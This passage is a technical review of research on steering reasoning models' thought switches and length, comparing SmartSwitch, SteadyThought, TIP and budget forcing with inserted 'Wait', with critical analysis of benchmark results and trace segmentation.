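Zhang and colleagues give an example in which QwQ-32B, working on a geometry problem from AIME 2025, writes that the properties of the nine-point circle might help, then writes "Alternatively" and switches to coordinates. Without intervention, the model goes through 126 thoughts and 31,812 tokens and gives a wrong answer. With SmartSwitch, the thought about the circle scores 0.711, the program sends the model back to it, and the model reaches the right answer after 22,580 tokens.

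The reported gains are much larger than TIP's. They also depend on the threshold to a surprising degree, as these AIME 2024 accuracies show:

| Threshold | 1.5B distilled | 7B distilled | 14B distilled | 32B distilled | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 28.9% | 55.5% | 69.7% | 72.6% | 79.5% |
| 0.68 | 30.0% | 53.3% | 66.7% | 63.3% | 73.3% |
| 0.69 | 30.0% | 43.3% | 70.0% | 63.3% | 73.3% |
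| 0.70 | 40.0% | 66.7% | 76.7% | 76.7% | 86.7% |
| 0.71 | 30.0% | 43.3% | 70.0% | 63.3% | 73.3% |

Moving the threshold from 0.70 to either 0.69 or 0.71 removes most or all of the gain and leaves three of the five models scoring lower than they do with no intervention. This may be because the thoughts' scores are close together. In the printed examples, the thoughts that triggered an intervention scored between 0.705 and 0.712. If most scores are that close, a threshold of 0.71 would miss many of them, and a threshold of 0.69 might let the program use up its three interruptions too early. But it would be strange for these two thresholds to produce exactly the same accuracy as each other in all five models.

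There are other reasons to be cautious about the SmartSwitch results. Zhang and colleagues describe the scores as averages over 32 runs, but every SmartSwitch score in the table corresponds to a whole number of problems solved out of 30, which would almost never happen so consistently with such averages. If the scores come from single runs, each problem is worth 3.3 points. Zhang and colleagues also compared thresholds on AIME 2024 itself, so the gain reported there at a threshold of 0.70 is probably too high.

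The choice of reward model matters nearly as much as the threshold. On AIME 2025, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 20.0% alone, 36.7% with the chosen reward model, and between 21.1% and 24.8% with three other reward models. When the program intervened at every switch, up to the same limit of three interventions, accuracy fell to 18.9%. The drop is too small to show that indiscriminate encouragement does harm, but it clearly didn't help.

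### SteadyThought: training a model to persist

Peng and colleagues train the model itself to prefer staying with a thought. They divide a trace into thoughts with their phrase list and entropy test, then make the model continue from each thought $T_i$ to an answer, given only the question and that thought. If the answer is right, they use the forced completion as the preferred continuation, $y_w$, and everything the model originally wrote after $T_i$ as the rejected one, $y_l$. Each of the four models supplied between 1,757 and 2,054 pairs.

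Training then lowers this loss, averaged over the pairs:

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left( \frac{\lambda}{|y_w|} \log \pi(y_w \mid q, T_i) - \frac{\lambda}{|y_l|} \log \pi(y_l \mid q, T_i) - m \right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability the model gives a continuation, $|y|$ is its length in tokens, and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. (Peng and colleagues write $\beta$ and $\gamma$ for $\lambda$ and $m$, which are unrelated to the $\beta$ and $\gamma$ above.) Dividing by length turns each term into an average per token, so that a long rejected continuation doesn't dominate the comparison. The margin $m$ pushes the model to make the preferred continuation clearly more likely.

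For the smallest model, $\lambda$ is 2 and $m$ is 1. If the log probability averages −0.4 per token for the preferred continuation and −0.3 for the rejected one, the expression in brackets is −0.8 + 0.6 − 1 = −1.2, and the loss is 1.46. If training moves the averages to −0.3 and −0.9, the expression becomes 0.2 and the loss falls to 0.60.

The two continuations in each pair differ in more than persistence. The preferred one is usually much shorter. During the forced completion, Peng and colleagues suppress "check", "verify" and "again" as well as "wait" and "but", so the preferred text contains almost no explicit checking. A rejected continuation can also end in the right answer. A model could therefore lower the loss by learning to be brief, check less or avoid certain words, without getting better at recognizing a promising thought.

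| Model | Average accuracy | Average tokens | AIME 2024 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B distilled | 55.4% → 57.3% | 6,682 → 4,680 | 27.5% → 30.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.2% → 84.2% | 6,122 → 4,011 | 62.1% → 64.6% |
| 14B distilled | 79.7% → 82.0% | 5,001 → 4,036 | 60.4% → 64.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.9% → 87.8% | 5,681 → 4,520 | 67.1% → 73.8% |

SteadyThought reduced the average number of tokens by 19% to 35%. The largest reduction Peng and colleagues report is 63.8%, for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K. Unlike NOWAIT, SteadyThought did not lower average accuracy for any model. The models also switched thoughts less often on problems they solved both before and after training.

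The rejected continuations seem to be necessary. When Peng and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model only to imitate the preferred ones, its responses became about as short, but its AIME accuracy fell from 27.5% to 20.8%.

### The token limit

Peng and colleagues stopped every response at 14,336 tokens, which makes the gains in accuracy hard to interpret. As in the experiments by Yu and colleagues, shorter reasoning can raise the score just by letting more responses finish. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time when it finishes, and 20% of its responses hit the limit. It scores 60%. If training reduces the unfinished share to 12%, the score rises to 66% even though the reasoning is no better.

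The token limit probably affected the AIME results a good deal, since Qwen3-8B averaged 10,895 tokens on AIME before training. On the polynomial problem, the original model found the right coefficients but ran out of tokens after 11 thoughts. The trained version answered correctly after 4 thoughts and 7,413 tokens.

Results in *SmartSwitch* also suggest that a longer token limit might have helped the 14-billion-parameter distilled model more than SteadyThought training did. Zhang and colleagues allowed 32,768 tokens and report that the model scored 69.7% on AIME 2024 with no intervention. Under the shorter limit, it scored 60.4% before SteadyThought training and 64.6% after it. The two setups may differ in other ways.

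TIP leaves the length of responses almost unchanged, so it doesn't help models finish more often, which makes the comparison with SteadyThought somewhat unfair to TIP. But finishing more often can't fully explain SteadyThought's results, because NOWAIT shortened the two distilled models' responses to AIME problems even more than SteadyThought did, yet lowered their accuracy.

### Wrong first thoughts and Chinese questions

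A model that learns to persist might also persist with bad ideas. To test this, Peng and colleagues collected traces whose first thought another language model had judged wrong, and had models continue from the end of that thought. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached the right answer in 13.2% of cases before training and 20.3% after. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 23.5% and 26.6%. Both models' continuations were about 30% shorter after training.

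So SteadyThought doesn't appear to trap models in wrong approaches, but it is less clear how much it improves recovery. Peng and colleagues don't give the number of traces in this test. The untrained Qwen3-8B also averaged 9,830 tokens after the wrong thought, so many of its attempts must have reached the limit or come close to it.

They also tested whether the models had merely learned to avoid the English words that the forced completions suppress, by giving Chinese exam questions to models trained only on English-language mathematics.

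| Model | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B distilled | 80.2% → 83.7% | 2,829 → 1,746 |
| Qwen3-8B | 86.0% → 88.4% | 4,420 → 1,872 |

The reductions of 38% and 58% are close to the 39% and 55% on MATH-500. If the models reasoned in Chinese, they can't have achieved this just by writing fewer English markers. But Peng and colleagues don't report the language of the traces, and a model can answer a Chinese question after reasoning in English. Even if the traces were in Chinese, the models might only have learned to avoid certain words, since a model that learns to avoid "wait" may also become less likely to write its Chinese equivalents. The test is better evidence that the models learned to be brief in general than that they learned to recognize a good thought.

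### What each method assumes about a marker

TIP and NOWAIT discourage every switch, including those a model needs to make. In the puzzles that Li and colleagues checked with a program, half of the steps flagged by switching words left a branch that could no longer succeed. TIP delays switches and makes them less likely for a while, whereas NOWAIT tries to stop the model from writing the words that signal them, which may be why it hurt performance more on hard problems.

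Retro-Search and SteadyThought instead have a model finish the current thought and compare the result with the known answer to test whether the thought could have succeeded. In Retro-Search, the model gets the whole trace up to the switch, so a rollout from the fifth thought can use results from the first four. SteadyThought's test is stricter because the model gets only the question and one thought. A success is therefore stronger evidence that the thought itself was useful, though the model might have solved the problem from the question alone. Neither test can run while a model works on a new problem, because both require a known answer. SmartSwitch therefore has to rely on a reward model's estimate, and its results depend on how accurate that estimate is.

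False boundaries also affect the methods differently. In Retro-Search, a "But" that doesn't begin a new thought wastes two rollouts at worst, or leads to a shorter solution that is still correct. In TIP, such a "But" restarts the penalty. In SteadyThought, a cut in the middle of a sound calculation can turn the rest of that calculation into the rejected continuation, so the model learns to avoid correct text.

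Switches without a marker are a greater problem for methods that act while the model writes, such as TIP and SmartSwitch, because these methods cannot respond to them. Retro-Search and SteadyThought need thought boundaries only while researchers prepare the training data, and the trained model then runs without a list of markers.

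## Adding "Wait" to prolong reasoning

Budget forcing adds reflection markers, whereas TIP and NOWAIT make them rarer. When a model is about to end its reasoning, the software blocks the ending and inserts "Wait" so that the model continues. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, January 2025) introduced the technique, which quickly became a standard way to make a model reason for longer. Whether the added reasoning helps is less clear than the original result suggests.

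### Budget forcing in s1

Muennighoff and colleagues looked for the simplest way to build a model that becomes more accurate as it reasons for longer. They collected 59,029 questions and kept 1,000. To narrow the set, they mainly dropped badly formatted questions and those that an ordinary Qwen model could already answer, then chose from 50 fields, favoring questions with long traces. A Gemini reasoning model wrote the traces, and only 53.6% reached the right answer. The team trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these examples for 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors to produce s1-32B.

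Budget forcing then controls how long s1-32B reasons. To shorten a trace, the software does the following:

1. It counts the tokens in the trace as the model writes them.
2. At a chosen limit, it inserts the end-of-thinking token, which normally marks the end of the trace. It can add "Final Answer:" as well.
3. The model gives the best answer it can from the reasoning so far.

To lengthen a trace, it intervenes when the model tries to finish:

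1. It blocks the end-of-thinking token.
2. It appends "Wait" to the trace.
3. The model continues from that word. When it next tries to stop, the software can repeat the process, up to a chosen number of times.

In an example from the paper, s1-32B counts the letter r in "raspberry", gets 2 and tries to stop. After the inserted "Wait", it rereads the question, counts again and gets 3.

On AIME 2024, accuracy rose from 50.0% without budget forcing to 56.7% with it. This became the best-known result about inserted markers, but the difference is only two problems out of 30, and the model gave one greedily decoded answer per problem. The gains leveled off at six insertions, and Muennighoff and colleagues found that blocking the end of the reasoning too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

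They also compared different strings, blocking the end of the trace twice each time:

| Inserted text | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forced continuation | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| Nothing (end blocked twice) | 50.0% | 90.2% | 55.1% |
| "Alternatively" | 50.0% | 92.2% | 59.6% |
| "Hmm" | 50.0% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| "Wait" | 53.3% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

"Wait" did best overall, but it beat "Hmm" by only one AIME problem (53.3% versus 50.0%). In another comparison in the same paper, between two models with those same AIME scores, the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −13 to +20 points. When the model was prevented from stopping but no word was inserted, it solved 14 fewer problems on MATH500 and five fewer on GPQA, so preventing it from stopping was not enough to improve its answers.

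Budget forcing can also shorten reasoning, which accounts for part of the reported benefit. Without budget forcing, s1-32B scored 92.6% on MATH500 and 56.6% on GPQA. An upper limit of about 30,000 tokens raised these scores to 93.0% and 57.6%, because it made the model output a guess when it was stuck in a loop. Inserting "Wait" did not raise the MATH500 score any further.

### Most of the curve comes from shortening

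Muennighoff and colleagues judged methods partly by a measure they call scaling. If the tests use $n$ different token counts, $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_n$, and the model's accuracy at $t_i$ tokens is $p_i$, scaling is the average slope over all pairs:

$$\text{Scaling} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \frac{p_j - p_i}{t_j - t_i}$$

The slope can be positive even if lengthening the reasoning doesn't improve accuracy. Suppose a model normally writes 8,000 tokens and scores 50%. Cutting it off at 4,000 and 2,000 tokens lowers the score to 40% and 20%, and adding "Wait" until the reasoning reaches 10,000 tokens leaves the score at 50%. The average slope is still about 3.8 percentage points per thousand tokens, entirely because cutting the reasoning short lowered the score.

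*It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, 2025) tested forcing an early answer and adding "Wait" separately on AIME 2024. Forcing an early answer steadily lowered accuracy in all four models where it worked, including two that had not been trained on long reasoning traces. Adding "Wait" produced no such trend. With s1, accuracy rose at the fourth insertion and fell at the fifth because the model kept changing its answer to one problem. Earlier, it had solved one problem after the first "Wait" but not the second, and another after the second but not the first. These reversals make a gain of two problems hard to interpret.

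Wu then added "Wait" twice for each of four models and measured how often the answer changed. The table shows averages over three runs, or two for DeepSeek-V3. An answer counts as unchanged if it matches the previous one.

| Model | Answer unchanged after first "Wait" | Answer unchanged after second "Wait" | Second response repeats the first word for word | Accuracy: start, one "Wait", two "Wait"s |
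|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B distilled from R1 | 98.9% | 97.8% | 55.6% | 77.8%, 77.8%, 77.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.0% | 98.3% | 86.7% | 28.3%, 30.0%, 30.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 70.0% | 82.0% | 1.1% | 15.6%, 16.7%, 18.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 85.6% | 87.8% | 12.0% | 13.3%, 14.4%, 15.6% |

The distilled model, the only one of the four built for long reasoning, changed one of 90 answers after the first "Wait" and two after the second. Models often opened with a phrase such as "Let's re-check this" and then repeated the same solution, which Wu calls "fake reflection". Raising the sampling temperature, which makes word choice more random, reduced the repetition but nearly destroyed the accuracy of the two Qwen models. The distilled model's accuracy did not collapse, but it still gave the same answer 96.7% of the time.

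Wu, however, added "Wait" after a complete response, rather than inside the trace as in *s1*, and sent the whole conversation back to the model. The model had already written an answer by then, which may have made it more likely to repeat itself.

### Rotating the phrase, and learning a new one

Muennighoff and colleagues suggested varying the inserted string to avoid loops. Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, rotating through "Wait", "Alternatively", "But hold on" and "But wait" for up to eight insertions, each followed by at most 2,048 tokens. They were testing a training method that rewards a model for progress during the trace as well as for a correct final answer.

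The results depended on the model. A 7-billion-parameter distilled model trained for progress held up better than its untrained and conventionally trained counterparts at two, four and six insertions, then dipped at eight. The conventionally trained version, which had learned from its own successful traces without the progress criterion, became less accurate throughout. But in a second experiment, which used a 1.5-billion-parameter model and reinforcement learning, all versions responded similarly to insertions. Rotating phrases therefore didn't prevent a decline. It may have delayed one, but Qu and colleagues didn't compare it with repeating "Wait".

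Perhaps no ordinary word is ideal. In *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling*, Ringel, Tolochinsky and Romano (2025) added a new token to the vocabulary to replace "Wait". They started with a copy of the embedding for "Wait" and trained only that copy, using reinforcement learning. The reward had one part for a correct answer and another for putting the answer in the requested box.

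The table shows accuracy with up to three forced continuations and a limit of 9,216 tokens. "Critique" stands for an explicit instruction to critique the previous step and try again.

| Model and test | No forcing | "Alternatively" | "Hmm" | "Wait" | Critique | Learned token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B distilled, GSM8K | 78.1% | 78.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 76.1% | 83.7% |
| 7B distilled, GSM8K | 88.8% | 89.3% | 91.2% | 91.7% | 88.9% | 94.9% |
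| 8B distilled, GSM8K | 78.4% | 79.8% | 85.2% | 84.9% | 77.8% | 93.8% |
| 1.5B distilled, AIME 2024 | 23.9% | 23.5% | 24.5% | 23.9% | 23.1% | 24.1% |
| 7B distilled, AIME 2024 | 46.1% | 46.5% | 47.2% | 47.2% | 46.4% | 46.8% |
| 8B distilled, AIME 2024 | 35.7% | 36.9% | 38.2% | 38.4% | 35.7% | 41.3% |

These are the best results for inserted markers so far, and they are much less noisy than those in *s1* because they use six answers per GSM8K question and 64 per AIME question. "Wait" clearly helped on GSM8K's school word problems, and the learned token helped more. On AIME, only the 8-billion-parameter model benefited noticeably. The token limit may explain some of this, since the marker is never inserted if a model runs out of tokens before it would have stopped reasoning. Under this limit, the 7-billion-parameter model gave a boxed final answer in only about 72% of its AIME responses.

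Some of the apparent gain also came from formatting. Ringel and colleagues first scored answers with a program that looked for a boxed answer. On GSM8K, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 66.0% without forcing, 62.9% with "Wait" and 80.9% with the learned token, so "Wait" appeared to hurt accuracy. But the model boxed its answer in only 77% of responses with "Wait", compared with 96% with the learned token. When a language model checked the answers that the program couldn't read, "Wait" scored slightly higher than no forcing, and the learned token's lead over no forcing shrank from 14.9 points to 5.6.

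The traces were also longer with the learned token, and Ringel and colleagues attribute part of the gains to the extra length. They argue that length isn't the whole explanation because the learned token also did better among responses of similar length. This comparison is limited evidence, though, because responses of the same length may come from different problems under each method.

### More tokens without the benefit

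In *s1*, the model learned from complete traces, but many models are trained by reinforcement learning with a fixed token limit and get no reward if they reach it without answering. *Budget Internalization* (Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2026) found that such a limit can permanently shorten a model's reasoning. They trained Qwen3.5-4B with a limit of 4,000 tokens. On AIME 2024 and 2025, it scored 34.8 points higher than the original model when both had 4,000 tokens, but 30.2 points lower when both had 64,000. With the larger limit, the trained model wrote only about 5,000 tokens on average, compared with 27,300 for the original.

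If the trained model lost accuracy only because it stopped too soon, adding "Wait" should restore some of that accuracy. Zavidnyi and colleagues removed the model's end-of-thinking token and final answer, appended "Wait", and repeated this up to four times. The responses grew by about 2,600 to 2,700 tokens. With the 64,000-token limit, accuracy didn't change on AIME, but it rose by 2.7 points on GPQA and 5.0 points on a set of programming problems.

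Zavidnyi and colleagues conclude that the training compressed the model's reasoning and did more than teach it to stop early. The AIME result supports them, but the test is weaker than it seems. The trained model's responses were 22,000 tokens shorter than the original's, and four insertions of "Wait" restored only about an eighth of that difference. The gains on the other two tests were small, but the trained model was about 9 points behind the original on each, so "Wait" recovered 30% of the loss on GPQA and more than half on programming. The experiment's clearest result is that adding "Wait" doesn't bring this model's reasoning close to its former length.

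Under the original 4,000-token limit, the same insertions lowered accuracy by 36 points on AIME and 51 on GPQA, presumably because the extra text pushed many answers past the limit.

### What could explain a gain

An inserted "Wait" could help for three reasons. The model gets more computation because it writes more tokens before it answers. The word might also prompt the model to check its work or to try a new line of reasoning. Budget forcing combines all three, so a rise in accuracy doesn't show which one was responsible.

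One way to test whether extra computation alone helps is to block the end of the trace without inserting a word. When Muennighoff and colleagues did this, accuracy stayed the same on AIME and fell on the other two tests, so computation alone didn't help s1-32B. But their comparison doesn't include token counts for the different strings, and a model that continues without a cue may write much less, or much worse text, than one that continues from "Wait". A better control, which none of these studies ran, would insert a neutral word such as "So" and allow the same number of tokens.

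Even if more computation helps, inserting "Wait" may not be the best way to use it. The same tokens could go to independent attempts at the problem, followed by a vote. Muennighoff and colleagues found that s1-32B did better than votes among up to 64 answers from the ordinary Qwen model, but the two differ in model as well as method, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better. Qu and colleagues had a 32-billion-parameter distilled model stop at different points in its own traces and answer at once. On problems where its traces were long, stopping early and voting over several answers often did better than letting one trace continue. Those traces contained only the model's own markers, but the result is a reason to compare voting with inserting "Wait".

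If "Wait" works by prompting the model to check its reasoning, then "Wait" and "Hmm" should do better than a neutral word, and an explicit instruction to check should do at least as well as they do. Ringel and colleagues made the second comparison but, again, did not test a neutral word. Their instruction to critique the previous step had almost no effect on the two larger models' GSM8K scores and lowered the smallest model's score by 2 points. This may be due to the wording more than to checking itself, because models rarely write themselves instructions in that form in the middle of a trace.

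In Ringel and colleagues' tests, "Alternatively" gained less than "Wait" on both GSM8K and MATH500 for all three models. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the GSM8K gains were 1.4 points for "Alternatively" and 6.5 for "Wait". If the benefit came mainly from starting a new line of reasoning, "Alternatively" should have worked best, since it introduces another approach more often than "Wait" does. The results instead fit the idea that models mostly benefit from catching slips, at least on easier problems, where the first method is usually sound. On the hardest problems, the differences between the words are too small to support any explanation.

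Comparing words is an indirect test, because a model can write "Alternatively" and then repeat itself, or write "Wait" and then change its method. A direct test would have people label each continuation as a repeat, a check or a new approach, then compare how often each kind corrects a wrong answer. None of these studies ran such a test, although Wu measured exact repeats. Ringel and colleagues found that the first word after their learned token often introduced a check or a second attempt.

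Research on uninterrupted traces gives a reason to doubt that trying a new approach at the end of a long trace works as well as starting over. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) collected 16 traces per question from each of ten models, on mathematics and science questions. They split the traces into chunks at keywords and had a language model label each chunk as progress or review, where review means rereading, checking or backtracking. The model's labels matched human labels 90% of the time. They then subtracted the average for each question so that hard questions couldn't create a false link between length and error.

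For most models, longer traces and traces with more review were less likely to reach the right answer than other traces for the same question. Claude 3.7 was an exception on mathematics, where more review went with higher accuracy. These findings don't contradict *s1*, because a model that has gone wrong has more to review, and nobody inserted a "Wait" into these traces. *s1* also reports that when responses were resampled until one fitted a given length, accuracy fell as the allowed length increased.

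Feng, Kempe and colleagues found that the share of steps in abandoned attempts predicted errors better than length or review did. They also have causal evidence that failed attempts contribute to errors. When they deleted a failed attempt from traces that had ended in a wrong answer and let the model continue, accuracy rose substantially. A failed attempt seems to bias what the model writes later, even after the model has abandoned it. Inserting "Wait" leaves all the earlier attempts in the trace.

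### Inserted markers as artificial boundaries

An inserted "Wait" shows only that the model would otherwise have stopped there, whereas a marker in an ordinary trace is at least a word the model generated itself. A rule that splits traces at markers treats both the same way, so it starts a new thought at the inserted "Wait" no matter what follows.

Suppose someone asks for the price of 12 pens at 2 euros for 3, and the software inserts "Wait" twice (in bold in this invented trace):

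> 12 pens are 4 groups of 3. Each group costs 2 euros, so the total is 8 euros. **Wait**, 12 pens are 4 groups of 3, and each group costs 2 euros. The total is 8 euros. **Wait**, let me re-check this. 12 pens are 4 groups of 3, so the total is 8 euros.

The marker lists from Retro-Search and from Wang and colleagues both yield a count of three thoughts and two switches. But the model had one line of reasoning, which it repeated twice. It would have stopped after the second paragraph if the software had not prevented it.

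Repeats like these can make up much of the text, and each of the exact copies in Wu's test would count as another thought.

Like other false cuts, inserted "Wait"s can raise the underthinking score, and they also add the tokens that are counted as wasted. Suppose a model follows a sound method for 1,000 tokens, makes a mistake at the end, and then repeats itself for 500 tokens after each of two insertions. If the judge accepts the first thought, the score rises from zero to 1 − 1,000/2,000, or 0.50.

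If a rule accepts markers only at the start of a paragraph, two research groups could get different counts from the same model just because one group's software inserts a blank line before "Wait".

Qu and colleagues use some of the same phrases to divide traces and to prolong reasoning. When they analyzed traces, they started a new "episode" wherever a step began with one of six phrases, provided each episode had at least three steps. Those six include all four phrases they rotate in budget forcing. The three-step minimum would keep some short repeats from counting as separate episodes, including both repeats in the trace about pens, but it would not exclude a long one.

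Their measure of progress copes better with artificial boundaries than a count does. For episode $z_j$ and question $q$, it is the change in the chance of a right answer if the model has to answer immediately:

$$r_j = P(\text{right} \mid q, z_0, \dots, z_j) - P(\text{right} \mid q, z_0, \dots, z_{j-1})$$

If the model would already answer "8 euros" after the second paragraph, each repeat scores roughly zero. But calculating this measure requires a known answer and many extra samples.

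Researchers who run the budget forcing themselves have an easier remedy. Their software can record where it inserts each word, so they can report inserted boundaries separately from the model's own. They still need to label the text after each insertion, since the model may have changed its approach there. Someone who receives only the finished traces can't make this correction, so anyone who publishes a collection of traces should say whether budget forcing was used to produce them.

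### Reasoning that continues after a forced end

Budget forcing can be very useful for shortening reasoning. At a limit of 4,000 tokens, the original Qwen3.5-4B almost never finished a response, and forcing it to answer raised accuracy by 8.9 points on AIME and 56.2 on GPQA. But the end-of-thinking token doesn't always stop the reasoning. Wu had to exclude the 32-billion-parameter distilled model from his shortening test because it kept reasoning regardless.

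Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, studied this with two methods that choose when to end a trace early. DEER prompts the model for a trial answer whenever it writes "Wait", and inserts the end-of-thinking token if the model is confident enough. DynaSoR prompts for a trial answer at regular intervals and ends the trace when the answers agree. Some models then kept reasoning where the answer should have been, and later wrote a second end-of-thinking token themselves. The table shows the share of all responses in which this happened.

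| Model | DEER, average of five tests | DynaSoR, average of five tests | DEER, AIME 2024 | DynaSoR, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B distilled | 2.2% | 2.5% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.3% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| 14B distilled | 16.3% | 28.4% | 26.7% | 40.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 33.9% | 22.8% | 50.0% | 43.3% |

Size can't be the only reason for the differences, because the two 14-billion-parameter models behave so differently. Koh and colleagues tested the distilled one more closely with DEER on MATH-500. The model never produced a second end token after ending its own trace. After a forced end, it produced one more often the more reasoning the software had cut off, up to about 40% of the time when at least nine-tenths was missing.

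The text before the second end token looks like an ordinary trace. In the affected AIME responses from the same model and method, it had a median of 4,674 tokens and 22 "Wait"s, compared with 463 tokens and no "Wait"s in the text after that token. Across five tests, the continued reasoning tended to be longer when the forced end had saved more tokens (a correlation of 0.67), as expected if the model were resuming the reasoning that the forced end had cut off.

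Koh and colleagues suspected that the model gave too little attention weight to the inserted token, meaning that the token had too little influence on the computation of later ones. They raised that weight. In the 99 affected MATH responses, the share with a second end token fell from 100% to 19.2%, and the average answer shrank from 1,678 tokens to 777. Accuracy in these responses also fell, from 91.9% to 79.8%, so the continued reasoning was probably helping. Accuracy over all 500 responses hardly changed, because the rest improved slightly.

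Segmentation usually starts by keeping only the text between the two thinking tags. A program that stops at the first end tag would miss all 22 of those "Wait"s and count thousands of tokens of reasoning as part of the answer. It would therefore undercount switches and overstate how much the early exit saved. Reading up to the last end tag fixes this for responses that contain a second one. A model could also keep reasoning without writing another end tag, so after a forced end it is safer to search the answer for markers too and report those matches separately.
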